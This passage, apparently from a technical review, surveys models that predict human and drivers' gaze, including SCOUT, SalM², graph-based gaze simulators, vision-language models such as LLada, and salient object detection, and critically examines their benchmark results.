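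| Yielding, no traffic lights | 2.59 | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.56 |
| Yielding, roundabout | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2.03 | 2.43 |
| Right of way, roundabout | 1.78 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.53 |

Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that SCOUT's labels improved its results by 10 to 30% for manoeuvres and intersections. The benefit was clearest for yielding at junctions without traffic lights, where SCOUT was worse than ViNet without the labels but clearly better with them. Giving extra weight to unusual frames, as Xia and colleagues had done, helped much less here.

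The labels made SCOUT's predictions worse at roundabouts when the driver had right of way, because the model learned to predict looks towards the sides of the road near intersections even in those frames.

The map worked almost as well as the labels overall, but less well during turns and yielding. One likely reason is that a map shows the junction but not which way the driver will go. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also tried adding the car's route, but only the part it had just driven, and this made little difference. They think a more detailed map, with lanes and other road users, would help more.

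SCOUT+ sometimes predicted that a driver would look at conflicting traffic when the driver did not. The benchmark counts these predictions as errors, even though the driver perhaps should have looked.

### How much comes from the road alone?

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also trained SCOUT+ on the map alone, without video, so it could not respond to cars, pedestrians or traffic lights. It had a KL divergence of 1.14 on DR(eye)VE, better than the 1.21 that ViNet achieved with video.

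The dataset is part of the explanation. Nearly half of DR(eye)VE's videos show the countryside or night-time roads with little traffic, where the shape of the road largely determines where drivers look. A good average score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts how drivers respond to other people.

On BDD-A, which has busier streets, the map-only model did much worse than the full one (1.57 against 1.01). But SCOUT's labels hardly helped there either, lowering the KL divergence from 1.04 to 1.02. BDD-A's clips focus on braking, which is usually a reaction to something visible, and the people who watched them in the laboratory had no turn to prepare for.

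### A model small enough for a car

A gaze model in a car has to keep up with the video while sharing a computer with other programs. Zhao, Mu and colleagues (2025) designed *SalM²* to do this. It predicts a gaze map from one frame and has only about 80,000 trainable parameters. Many of its layers use Mamba, a design whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of its input.

| Model | Trainable parameters | Billions of operations | CC on BDD-A | KL on BDD-A |
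|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalM² | 0.08 million | 4.45 | 0.64 | 1.08 |
| CDNN | 0.68 million | 7.10 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| SCOUT, no labels | 4.96 million | 17.72 | 0.63 | 1.04 |

SalM² is about as accurate as SCOUT on BDD-A but uses a quarter of the computation. On DrFixD-rainy, a dataset of driving in the rain, it had the highest correlation of the eight models that Zhao and colleagues compared.

However, the parameter count leaves out a large part of SalM², the version of CLIP it uses to represent what is happening in the scene. Training doesn't change CLIP, so its parameters don't count as trainable, but they still take up memory.

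CLIP may be unnecessary. The small network alone had a KL divergence of 1.09 on BDD-A, compared with 1.08 with CLIP, and did slightly better on DrFixD-rainy, at 0.46 compared with 0.47. Zhao and colleagues show two scenes, one with a car crossing and one with a pedestrian about to cross, in which CLIP helped the model highlight the right place promptly. Such moments may be too rare to affect an average, but two examples can't show how often CLIP helps.

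*DiffAttn* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts a driver's gaze using diffusion, the method behind many image generators. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by features of the road scene, until a gaze map remains. It also includes a layer from a large language model to make its predictions more sensitive to signs of danger.

### From gaze maps to gaze paths

A gaze map does not show the order in which someone looked at things, or how long each look lasted. Suppose a map has equal peaks on a pedestrian and the car ahead. One driver might have looked at the pedestrian first and then the car, while another might have looked at the car first and noticed the pedestrian later. Both drivers could produce the same map, even though the second would have less time to react to the pedestrian.

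Palmer and colleagues therefore predict the next gaze position 20 times a second. They first convert the video into a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. Each vehicle, pedestrian, traffic light and stop sign that a detector finds has its own node, as do the drivable part of the road and the driver's gaze point. Each object's node stores the object's position, size, appearance and estimated distance. The gaze node stores the same kind of information about a small area around the gaze point.

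Edges connect all nodes from the same moment, and connect earlier nodes to nodes up to 16 steps later. Each edge records how far apart its two nodes are in space and time and how similar they look. A transformer, a network built around attention, uses these connections to update every node. The prediction for a pedestrian can then depend, for example, on how close the pedestrian is to the driver's current gaze and whether the driver has looked there in the past second.

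Every node in the latest step then contributes one Gaussian to a mixture:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu_k,\,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability density of the next gaze position, and $K$ is the number of nodes. For an object, the centre $\mu_k$ stays close to the object's middle, while $\Sigma_k$ sets the Gaussian's width and shape. The weights $\pi_k$ add up to one. If the gaze node has a weight of 0.9, the gaze will probably stay where it is, continuing a fixation. The remaining 0.1 might go mostly to a pedestrian. If these weights stayed the same, the gaze would move on after ten steps on average, or half a second.

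To simulate a path, the program starts with one second of a real person's gaze. It draws a random position from the mixture, adds it to the graph as the new gaze node, and repeats this until the end of the video. Each run gives a different path, as different people would. Combining the fixations from 50 runs gives a gaze map.

The table compares the simulator with other models on Focus100. The last column gives each model's information gain, which is its score minus the score of a single Gaussian fitted to all the training fixations.

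| | Mean fixation (s) | Fixations per second | Time to first look at a hazard (s) | NSS of map | Gain of map (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.61 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Graph-based simulator | 0.41 | 1.64 | 0.59 | 4.86 | 0.90 |
| GLC, for first-person video | 0.21 | 0.57 | 1.72 | 4.48 | 0.33 |
| ViNet | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2.90 | 4.31 | 0.64 |
| SCOUT, no labels | 0.12 | 0.05 | 3.62 | 4.15 | 0.61 |
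| DR(eye)VE network | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2.77 | 3.75 | 0.21 |

The simulator's fixations closely resemble people's, but the comparison puts the other models at a disadvantage. Those models produce only maps, so Palmer and colleagues made paths from them by drawing a separate random point for each frame. Even a perfect map would give a jittery path that way, because each point is drawn without regard to the one before it. The other models' poor results in the first three columns show that a series of maps isn't enough to produce a realistic path, but they are weak evidence of the maps' quality.

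The simulator also leads in the last two columns, which are a fairer test. But on MAAD, ViNet's maps were clearly better, with an NSS of 5.73 against the simulator's 4.93 and a gain of 0.94 bits against 0.45. The unaltered part of MAAD has only eight videos, so neither result is enough to establish which model makes better maps.

It is also easier to produce fixations of the right length than to look at the right thing at the right time. Palmer and colleagues matched each simulated path on Focus100 with the most similar human path and measured how closely the two moved together. The score was 0.22 for the simulator and 0.23 for ViNet, compared with 0.46 when human paths were matched with each other. On a measure that allows for differences in timing, the simulator scored better than all the other methods, but another person's path was a considerably better match.

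Tying the Gaussians to objects was important. When Palmer and colleagues replaced them with ten unattached Gaussians, the score for moving together fell from 0.22 to 0.14. Cutting the model's history from one second to one step lowered the score only to 0.17.

The simulator depends on its object detector, and it can misjudge which objects matter. In one test clip, the simulated gaze followed a pedestrian across the road, but the real viewers' gaze did not. The simulator also has no information about where the driver intends to go. Palmer and colleagues see this as a natural addition, and SCOUT's results at junctions suggest it would help.

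*GazeFlow* (2026) generates gaze paths for video from head-worn cameras, which record activities such as cooking. It uses flow matching, which trains a model to turn random noise into a complete path. The model generates all the gaze positions together from the entire video, so each predicted glance can depend on later events as well as earlier ones. This is useful for analysing recordings, but a car would need a version that uses only the frames recorded so far.

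## Can vision-language models predict or explain gaze?

A gaze map can show that a driver will probably look at a cyclist, but not why, such as that the driver is about to turn across the cyclist's path. Vision-language models can put such a reason into words, so some researchers have trained them on drivers' gaze together with written explanations. Others have asked existing models where people would look, without training them on gaze.

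### How LLada produces a map and a reason

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Where, What, Why*, introduced LLada, which predicts where a driver will look, names what is there and gives a reason. Suppose the car is approaching a junction and a cyclist is coming the other way:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the video frame into visual tokens, lists of numbers that each describe a small patch of the picture. An added layer converts them into a form the language model can process.
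2. A written description of the situation, such as the weather, the type of road and what the car is doing, becomes a series of text tokens.
3. Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, processes both kinds of token. It writes what the driver will look at and why. Its output also includes a special attention token, which isn't a word. Training shapes the numbers behind this token so that they carry information useful for predicting gaze.
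4. A decoder combines the attention token with the visual tokens.
5. Five convolutional layers turn the result into a gaze map the size of the picture.

The fourth step uses cross-attention, as SCOUT does, but with a single query:

$$h'_i = h_i + \mathrm{CA}(a, h)$$

Here $h_i$ is the visual token for patch $i$, $a$ is the attention token, and $\mathrm{CA}(a,h)$ is a weighted average of information from all the patches. The decoder adds the same result to every patch, so the attention token can't directly mark the cyclist's position. It can only change how the later layers respond to what each patch contains, for example by making them respond more strongly to patches that contain cyclists.

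During training, Zhou and colleagues compared the map with recorded gaze and the text with a reference text. They left CLIP unchanged, adjusted Vicuna through a small set of added weights and trained the decoder from scratch.

### The W3DA dataset

The training data came from W3DA, which has 69,980 frames from 3,548 videos. Zhou and colleagues took the videos and gaze maps from DR(eye)VE, LBW, BDD-A and DADA-2000. About a third of the frames show ordinary driving, a third critical situations such as sudden braking, and a third accidents. To avoid long stretches in which drivers just watch the car ahead, the researchers kept a frame only if the scene, the gaze map or the things people looked at had changed enough since the last kept frame.

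Another vision-language model, Qwen-VL-Max, drafted the text. It received each frame with a grey mask showing where people had looked, a description of the situation and an instruction to imagine driving the car. It had to count the regions of attention, name them and give a reason for each. Experts removed objects that weren't in the picture, added important ones the model had missed and corrected reasons that didn't fit the scene. The final reasons average 24 words.

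### Does language improve the maps?

Zhou and colleagues compared LLada with ten other models on W3DA. Each cell below gives LLada's score first, then the best score among the others:

| Scenes | KL | CC | SIM | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 1.22, 1.98 | 0.58, 0.57 | 0.44, 0.46 | 5.38, 4.66 |
| Critical situations | 1.23, 1.59 | 0.58, 0.57 | 0.42, 0.43 | 5.27, 5.44 |
| Accidents | 1.93, 2.18 | 0.40, 0.39 | 0.26, 0.29 | 3.22, 3.43 |

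According to the LLada paper, the model surpassed every other method in every scenario, but that is true only for KL divergence, correlation and AUC. The improvement is large in KL divergence and tiny in correlation. LLada probably makes fewer confident mistakes, but it matches the overall shape of the human maps only slightly better.

A large language model doesn't seem necessary for an accurate map either. On BDD-A's test set, LLada had a KL divergence of 1.16 and a correlation of 0.60. The much smaller SalM² from the previous section scored 1.08 and 0.64 on the same dataset. The two groups may have prepared the data differently, so the exact gap may not be reliable.

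Comparisons between versions of LLada are better evidence that language can help. Zhou and colleagues found that LLada produced better maps when it was also trained to name what people looked at than when it was trained on maps alone. Training it to give reasons as well improved the maps further.

Hamid, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *FSDAM*, found that the benefit of training a model on gaze and text together depends on how it combines the two tasks. When the tasks shared a cross-attention module, the model's KL divergence was 4% worse than after training on gaze alone. It was 32% better when they gave each task its own module and trained the model to match the image features at the predicted gaze location with the text.

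Hamid and colleagues' model needed only 90 training examples from BDD-A to reach a KL divergence of 1.13 and a correlation of 0.60 on that dataset, about the same as LLada. Even with five examples, it reached 1.17 and 0.58. LLada did much worse when they trained it on the same 90 examples, reaching only 1.86 and 0.37. Pretrained features evidently contain much of what a model needs to predict gaze in BDD-A, but the model's design still matters when examples are scarce.

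### Are the reasons explanations?

The reference texts for LLada's explanations are plausible accounts that a model wrote and experts corrected. Nobody asked the people in the recordings why they had looked where they did. LLada's own reasons sound sensible. For example, when a pedestrian was in front of the car, it described the driver as "assessing the pedestrian's movement and speed to avoid a potential collision".

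About two thirds of the frames come from BDD-A and DADA-2000, whose gaze data was recorded in a laboratory from viewers who weren't driving. Qwen-VL-Max was still instructed to consider how each glance affected upcoming driving decisions. Each gaze map in those datasets also merges data from several viewers, who may have looked at the same car for different reasons.

The instructions also made aimless glances look purposeful, because every reason had to begin with "To". The experts then revised the reasons to agree with traffic rules and driving intuition. Some of DR(eye)VE's drivers looked at advertisements, but this procedure would tend to give such glances a driving-related purpose. For frames just before an accident, the instructions included the accident and its cause, which the viewers could not yet have known.

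On ordinary driving, LLada scored 0.44 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the reference. GazeXplain, another model that produces both maps and text, scored 0.31. LLada is therefore better at reproducing this kind of reference text, but the scores don't show that it is better at identifying why people looked somewhere.

Descriptions of what people looked at are easier to trust than explanations of why, since anyone can compare the descriptions with the picture and the gaze map. *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports that a small amount of expert-refined text improves such descriptions. Testing the explanations would require a different experiment. For example, researchers could have drivers go through the same junction twice, once turning and once going straight, and see whether the glance at the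 side road disappears when they don't turn.

The text might not explain LLada's own prediction either. The map and the text come from the same network, but its training objective doesn't require them to agree.

### Asking a model to search

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, can predict how people's gaze changes with their task. The models had no gaze training, so they had to rely on what they had learned from pictures and text.

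Zhang used 4,887 photographs from two existing datasets. Ten people had searched each picture for an object, such as a bottle, and ten others had studied it for a memory test. The target was missing from 2,413 pictures but always belonged in that kind of scene, as a sink belongs in a kitchen. The pictures were chosen to exclude people and animals, so faces could not account for the results.

Each model received instructions similar to those for the people. In the search task, it had to point to the target if it was visible, or otherwise to every place it would check. In the memory task, it had to point to the places it would naturally look at. Zhang collected 20 answers per picture, kept the first five points of each and blurred them into a map in the same way as the human fixations. The table gives the average correlations between the maps:

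| Pictures | Model's task | Qwen and searchers | Qwen and memorisers | Gemma and searchers | Gemma and memorisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | Search | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Target present | Memorise | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Target absent | Search | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Target absent | Memorise | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

In every row, the model agreed better with people doing the same task. The high numbers for visible targets mainly show that the models can find an object and point to it. Absent targets are a better test because a model has to work out where a bottle would probably be.

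Zhang cites earlier results on the same dataset. DeepGaze II had correlations of 0.24 when the search target was present, 0.30 when it was absent and 0.46 on the memory task. A model trained on fixations from these datasets reached 0.68, 0.54 and 0.59. Qwen and Gemma did slightly better than the trained model when the target was present, but worse on the other two tasks. Their advantage over DeepGaze II in search is unsurprising, since DeepGaze II cannot take the target into account. On the memory task, they did only about as well as DeepGaze II.

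Zhang also looked for these priorities inside the models. When a model processes the word "bottle", its attention layers give different weights to different parts of the picture. Zhang subtracted the weights for the rest of the prompt and mapped what was left. The pattern was the same but weaker. When the target was absent, Qwen's search map had a correlation of 0.21 with where the searchers looked and 0.15 with where the memorisers looked. This method did use a little gaze data, because Zhang chose the layers for the search maps by how well they matched human fixations on 54 other pictures.

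The models were much worse at predicting the order of fixations. In the search task with absent targets, the order they predicted was hardly closer to people's than a random shuffle of the same points. Qwen's answers often stated that there was no bottle before listing places where one might have been, whereas people have to look in those places to find out.

Some of this agreement may require only learned associations between words and pictures. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) reports that attribution maps from CLIP, a much simpler model, predict which objects people tend to look at while listening to a sentence.

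### Could centre bias explain the agreement?

Zhang measured how far the first points were from the middle of the picture when the target was absent. People favoured the middle in both tasks, but the models did so only in the memory task. The models' agreement with people searching for absent targets is therefore unlikely to be explained by a preference for the middle.

Centre bias could explain much more of the agreement in the memory task. People looked closer to the middle when memorising than when searching, so a centre-only map would probably match the memorisers better than the searchers. The models' correlations of 0.42 to 0.48 are also close to the 0.45 that centre bias alone scores on MIT300, although the pictures and the blurring are different. Zhang doesn't report a score for a centre-only map on these pictures, so it's unclear how much the models add.

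### GPT-4o and safety-relevant scenes

The same problem is more serious in Wang and Vallejo (2026), *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*. Ten students wore eye-tracking glasses while looking at 33 pictures for ten seconds each. The pictures showed streets, corridors, public spaces and green areas, and some included possible dangers. The students expected to choose their most and least favourite pictures afterwards, so they had no particular reason to search for hazards.

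Wang and Vallejo asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for 20 to 25 points where people would look and a weight for each. They blurred these points into a map and repeated the procedure with three other models, whose exact versions they don't give:

| Model | CC | NSS | KL | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.77 | 0.81 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.57 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.51 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 0.82 |
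| Claude | 0.43 | 0.83 | 2.35 | 0.78 |

The only baseline was the chance AUC of 0.5, which is very easy to beat. On MIT300, centre bias alone has an AUC of 0.78, an NSS of 1.10 and a correlation of 0.45. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, partly because Wang and Vallejo counted every pixel above a threshold in the human map as fixated. But centre bias could still account for much of the agreement.

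The prompt also helped the models considerably by asking for a mild centre bias and telling them to give high weights to faces, people, vehicles, hazards, animals and readable text. The experiment therefore partly tests how well a model can locate these things.

Wang and Vallejo conclude that GPT-4o can identify regions of potential risk that broadly match where people look. Their data support a weaker conclusion. Nobody marked where the risks were, so a model could score well by choosing faces and signs while missing the hazard.

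### Results with newer models

*UIGaze* (Song, Lee and Seo, 2026) tested nine models on 1,980 posters and screenshots of websites, desktop programs and phone apps, using gaze recordings from 62 people. GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation, 0.41, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.34. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 0.14, although a Gemini model had the highest correlation in the safety study. Rankings from one kind of picture and prompt evidently don't carry over to another. A model may also correctly identify what people look at but give the wrong coordinates for it.

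Agreement rose with viewing time. GPT-5.4's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with people's gaze in the first second and 0.41 with their gaze over seven seconds. Song and colleagues conclude that the models predict exploration better than first glances. The prompt may partly explain the difference, because it asked for 30 to 50 points, which would fit a longer, more spread-out recording better. This study has no centre-bias baseline either.

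Wen and colleagues' object-removal method avoids the problem of coordinates because GPT-5.4 only has to describe the pictures. The method also performed about as well as DeepGaze IIE in a larger test with 40 pictures and 6,720 viewers.

The newest vision-language model identified by version in these studies is Gemma 4, released in April 2026, so later models may do better.

For driving, Wu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Physics-informed Spatial Intelligence with Human Priors*, asked models to predict the next gaze map from the previous five. Two older models, Qwen-VL-2.5-7B and InternVL2.5-26B, achieved correlations of 0.95, far above the scores in the other studies, but Wu and colleagues found that both had just averaged the five maps. Gaze often changes little from one frame to the next, and each recorded map already combined six frames, so averaging works well even if a model uses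 no information about the road. A useful test of driving knowledge would have to withhold the earlier maps or use their average as a baseline.

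## Do gaze predictions find the important objects in a scene?

Gaze models score locations, but many of their uses depend on objects. On a busy street, drivers might look mostly at the car ahead, while a yellow advertisement stands out more and their next decision depends on a child half hidden behind a van. All three objects could be called important. Salient object detection, the best-developed method for picking out objects, mostly finds ones that stand out, like the advertisement.

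### A mask instead of a density

A salient object detector outputs a mask of whole objects. It usually learns from hand-drawn outlines, so it needs no eye-tracking data. The mask needs sharp edges, whereas a gaze map can be slightly blurred with little loss.

The usual scores compare areas. Precision $P$ is the share of the predicted mask that lies inside the drawn outline, and recall $R$ is the share of the outlined object that the mask covers. The F-measure combines them:

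$$F = \frac{(1+\alpha)\,P\,R}{\alpha P + R}$$

Researchers often set $\alpha$ to 0.3, which gives precision more weight. Many also report the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between a pixel's predicted and correct values on a scale from 0 to 1.

Borji (2014) points out in *What is a salient object?* that a model that is excellent at predicting gaze should in principle do badly at segmenting salient objects, and vice versa. Suppose the dog on the beach covers 1,000 pixels, and thresholding a perfect gaze map leaves 200 pixels, all on the dog's face. Precision is 1, recall is 0.2 and the F-measure is only 0.52. A perfect mask of the dog would predict gaze poorly, because it gives the tail the same value as the face.

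### Ranking objects with a gaze map

Given a fixation density $p$ and a mask for each object, a program can rank the objects by the sum or the average of the density inside each mask:

$$S_k = \sum_{x \in k} p(x) \qquad A_k = \frac{S_k}{|k|}$$

Here $|k|$ is the number of pixels in object $k$. In this invented street scene, the average is easier to read as a multiple of what the object would get if fixations were spread evenly over the frame:

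| Object | Share of frame | Sum | Average (even spread = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 20% | 0.40 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | 1% | 0.10 | 10 |
| Parked car | 5% | 0.05 | 1 |

The sum ranks the bus above the pedestrian, and the average reverses that order. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The sum is the predicted share of fixations on the object. If a viewer made nine independent fixations, the chance of at least one landing on the pedestrian would be $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61%, compared with 99% for the bus. Real fixations aren't independent, so these figures are rough.

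The average corrects for size, but it is unreliable for small objects. A litter bin beside the pedestrian can get a high average just because blur in the map spreads the pedestrian's high values onto it. The average can also undervalue the bus if everyone looks at its indicator light, since low values across the rest of the bus bring the average down. Using the highest value inside each mask avoids this problem, but a single noisy pixel can then determine the ranking.

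The choice between the sum and the peak can affect a dataset's labels. Borji defined the most salient object as the one that attracts the largest share of fixations, which corresponds to the sum, but labeled the pictures by taking the object at the peak of the fixation map. In the street scene, that object would probably be the pedestrian instead of the bus.

### Do people look at what they call salient?

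Borji also asked 70 students to outline the object that stood out most in each of 120 photographs. On average, the area shared by two students' outlines was only 37% of the total area the two covered. Students agreed well when a photograph had one distinct sign, person or animal, and poorly when several objects stood out. A map of all the outlines predicted other people's free-viewing fixations about as well as the 1998 saliency model did, with a shuffled AUC of 0.62, where chance is 0.5. Outlines and fixations are therefore related, but not closely enough for one to replace the other.

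A larger comparison comes from Koehler, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *What do saliency models predict?* They used 800 photographs and gave separate groups different tasks:

- 100 people clicked on whatever was most salient;
- 22 looked freely;
- 20 judged whether the most salient thing was on the left or the right;
- 38 checked whether a named object was present.

Three saliency models from before deep learning predicted the clicks, and the eye movements of people judging saliency, better than they predicted eye movements during free viewing. In slides about the study, Bylinskii (2014) reports that the advantage for clicks held on all three metrics. Clicks varied more between people than the first two fixations did, and about as much as later fixations, so the advantage was not due to people agreeing more about where to click.

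Bylinskii suggests that free viewers may set themselves a task, such as looking at faces, animals and text. The three models had no detectors for these. Current gaze models respond strongly to them and are trained on free viewing, so they might well predict free viewing better than clicks. The study is good evidence that conspicuous things differ from the things people look at, but its ranking of the tasks may not hold for newer models.

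Free viewing still had a lot in common with judging saliency. Pictures that produced widely scattered fixations in one task tended to do so in the other. What stands out matters less once people have a target. The models predicted the fixations of people searching for a named object worse than those of people judging saliency, even though the searchers agreed most about where to look.

### Using fixations to choose what to outline

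Detecting a salient object involves choosing it and then finding its edges. Borji built a simple program that separates these steps. It takes a map from a fixation model and keeps the places with values above 70% of the map's maximum. It then divides the picture into patches of similar colour, selects those that overlap the kept places and fills any holes. It discards patches that touch the edge of the picture because they are probably background.

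The table gives F-measures on three datasets. Most pictures in MSRA-5K have one large object near the middle. The 900 pictures in Judd-A, which come from MIT1003, are more cluttered. Bruce-A has the 120 pictures that the students outlined.

| Method | MSRA-5K | Judd-A | Bruce-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all outlines, same map for every picture | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| CBsal, a salient object detector | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
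| PCA, a salient object detector | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| AWS, a fixation model | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| AWS with Borji's outlining step | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Human fixations with Borji's outlining step | – | 0.55 | 0.31 |

On MSRA-5K, AWS did no better than one fixed map, but with the outlining step it did almost as well as the best detector, so the detectors' advantage there evidently came from drawing edges. All the detectors did much worse when a picture had several objects to choose from.

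On Judd-A, the fixation model with outlining beat every detector tested. But fixations had determined the correct object in that dataset, which favours a method based on fixations. On Bruce-A, where people chose the object directly, the advantage disappeared. Even real fixations scored only 0.31, partly because the objects were small and because viewers sometimes looked more at one object while the students outlined another.

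In *The Secrets of Salient Object Segmentation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2014) reversed the order of the steps. Their method first proposes outlines for many objects, then scores them using predicted fixations. They also criticised existing benchmarks for overemphasising stereotypical ideas of saliency.

Fixations can also reveal more objects than a dataset's labels contain. *Personal Fixations-Based Object Segmentation with Object Localization and Boundary Preservation* (2021) describes a network that outlines whatever a particular person looked at. In the paper's example pictures from two salient object datasets, the network's masks always included the labelled object. In some pictures, they also included other objects the person had looked at, which the labels and two salient object detectors left out. The detectors sometimes disagreed about which object was salient. These are only examples,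 but they suggest using fixations to propose candidate objects and another method to choose between them.

### Salient object detection in 2025 and 2026

Outlining has improved a lot since those early programs. *Is It Time for the Renaissance of Salient Object Detection* (2026) compares recent methods on several test sets, including NJUD, whose photographs come with depth maps. On NJUD, MambaSOD, from 2025, has an F-measure of 0.937 and a mean absolute error of 0.027. Two methods from 2026 score slightly lower: STENet has an F-measure of 0.930 and an error of 0.029, and HMaT-D has 0.929 and 0.032. A 2025 method that trains on weaker labels than full outlines does nearly as well, with an F-measure of 0.912 and an error of 0.038.

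The 2026 methods did not improve on the best 2025 result for this dataset, so scores on it may have little room left to rise. Choosing between competing objects may still be unsolved, because a high average score can come from pictures in which the choice is obvious.

Some researchers are now trying to cover the whole field with one design. *Samba+* (2026), for example, proposes one based on Mamba, the efficient architecture that SalM² uses to predict drivers' gaze.

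### DriverGaze360-Net: learning which objects drivers look at

For driving, whether the driver looks at an object usually matters more than how conspicuous the object is. DriverGaze360-Net, which Govil and colleagues trained on their 360-degree simulator recordings, jointly predicts a gaze map and a mask of the objects the driver attends to.

The model joins the pictures from five cameras into one wide strip and processes 16 frames, about half a second of driving. A video transformer extracts features, and a shared decoder combines them. The network then splits into two branches. One predicts the gaze map, and the other labels each pixel as background or as part of an attended vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist, sign or traffic light. The two branches have equal weight in training.

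The labels for the second branch come from the recorded gaze. Govil and colleagues keep the parts of the gaze map above a threshold and label a whole object as attended if any of it overlaps them. If a driver looks at a pedestrian in front of a bus, the bus will probably be labelled as attended too.

To measure the effect of the object branch, they trained the network in three ways:

| Training target | KL | CC | NSS |
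|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze map only | 1.127 | 0.654 | 6.16 |
| Gaze map and all objects | 1.092 | 0.659 | 6.17 |
| Gaze map and attended objects | 1.067 | 0.667 | 6.31 |

The object branch improved the KL divergence by about 5% and the correlation by 2%, which are useful but small gains. Learning to outline objects of any kind accounted for more than half of the improvement in KL divergence, and restricting the labels to attended objects added the rest. Even without the object branch, the network was well ahead of the best rival model, FBLNet, which had a KL divergence of 1.215.

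### Separate maps for the scene and its objects

A mask of attended objects doesn't show how gaze is distributed within each object. *From Scene to Object* (Ke, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DualGaze-VLM, which predicts a gaze map for the whole scene and another for each object it names.

Ke and colleagues first had to make object-level labels for W3DA, the dataset behind LLada. The vision-language model Qwen3.5-Plus received each frame with its gaze map, located the bright areas of the map and described the objects there. A segmentation program, SAM3, then proposed masks from each description. The researchers kept masks whose average gaze value was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If none passed, they kept the one with the highest average, as long as some gaze fell on it. The mask of a long bus could therefore be kept even if people looked only at one end. They then multiplied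 the scene's gaze map by the mask to get the label for that object.

DualGaze-VLM is built on Qwen3-VL-8B. Like LLada, it uses a special token to guide the gaze map for the whole scene, but it guides each object's map with the first token of that object's description. Cross-attention combines this token with the image features, and a gate strengthens some features and weakens others. A shared decoder then makes the map. The model can produce one map for "the pedestrian on the left" and another for "the black car" from the same picture.

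| Scenes | KL, best earlier model | KL, DualGaze-VLM | CC, best earlier model | CC, DualGaze-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 1.22 | 1.23 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Critical situations | 1.22 | 1.11 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Accidents | 1.84 | 1.70 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Ke and colleagues credit much of the improvement to object-level training, but they never tested the model without its object branch, so that branch's effect on the scene map is unknown. Their model also uses a newer language model than LLada does, which could explain part of the improvement. They did test the new labels and the gate, which together lowered the KL divergence of the object-level maps from 2.37 to 2.28 and raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.42. Neither achieved as much alone.

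They also found more attended objects per frame in accident videos (2.6) than in ordinary driving (about 1.1), and interpreted the difference as an effect of risk. But each gaze map for the accident videos combines the gaze of several laboratory viewers, while each map for ordinary driving comes from one driver. Several people will usually look at more objects in total than one person, whatever the risk.

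### Does being looked at make an object important?

Objects that people look at tend to matter more than the rest. *Seeing with Humans* (2016) tested this by restricting an object-recognition program to the parts of pictures that people had looked at. These parts were more useful for recognising objects that people mentioned when describing the picture than for recognising objects they left out. But some objects important to the scene, such as a bench, attracted little gaze.

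Drivers' gaze can also miss important objects, because drivers may monitor some road users with peripheral vision alone. In a 2018 review, Borji noted that even the best gaze models gave too much weight to people and text, and argued that they would need to work out which road sign is the most informative.

People's judgements of gaze maps are not a reliable test of whether the maps find the important objects. Ke and colleagues showed 20 people maps from DualGaze-VLM and maps of real gaze, and asked whether each came from a human driver. The participants said yes to 88% of the model's maps but only 56% of the real ones. The model's maps may look more sensible because they are tidier than real gaze, which includes glances with no obvious purpose.

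Neither driving study labelled which objects mattered for the driver's next decision. With labels based on gaze, a parked car that the driver glanced at counts as attended, and a cyclist the driver failed to notice counts as background. A network that reproduced these labels perfectly would also miss the cyclist. Researchers could get better labels for importance from a simulator, by replaying a scene with one object removed and checking whether drivers brake or steer differently.

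## Does human gaze help a machine anticipate hazards?

A program that anticipates accidents from dashcam video has only a few seconds to recognise coming danger. The usual training label gives the time of the crash but not where in the picture the danger came from. Human gaze could provide that location, and if people look at hazards before the danger is obvious, it could also help the program react earlier. Several groups have therefore trained accident predictors on gaze.

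### How early people find a hazard

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, showed 24 licensed drivers excerpts from 174 dashcam videos of collisions and near-collisions. Each excerpt lasted 360 milliseconds, about long enough for one fixation. The drivers then clicked where they thought the most likely hazard was. The study defined a hazard's onset as the first visible sign of a coming collision. Each video supplied four excerpts: 2 seconds before onset, half a second before onset, at onset, and just before the driver in the video reacted.

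Clicks became more accurate with each later excerpt, and drivers agreed more about where to click. Both measures changed most between 2 seconds and half a second before onset, which is partly to be expected because that interval is three times as long as the next one. People can evidently use the road layout and the traffic to guess where a hazard will start before there is any visible sign of it. However, the drivers saw excerpts from the same videos in four successive blocks, so familiarity may have helped them in the later ones.

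The clicks had an average correlation of 0.52 with the fixations of 30 other drivers who had watched the same videos. Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers look where they expect hazards. The correlation is moderate, and some of it could arise because both clicks and fixations tend to fall on the road ahead, whatever is happening there.

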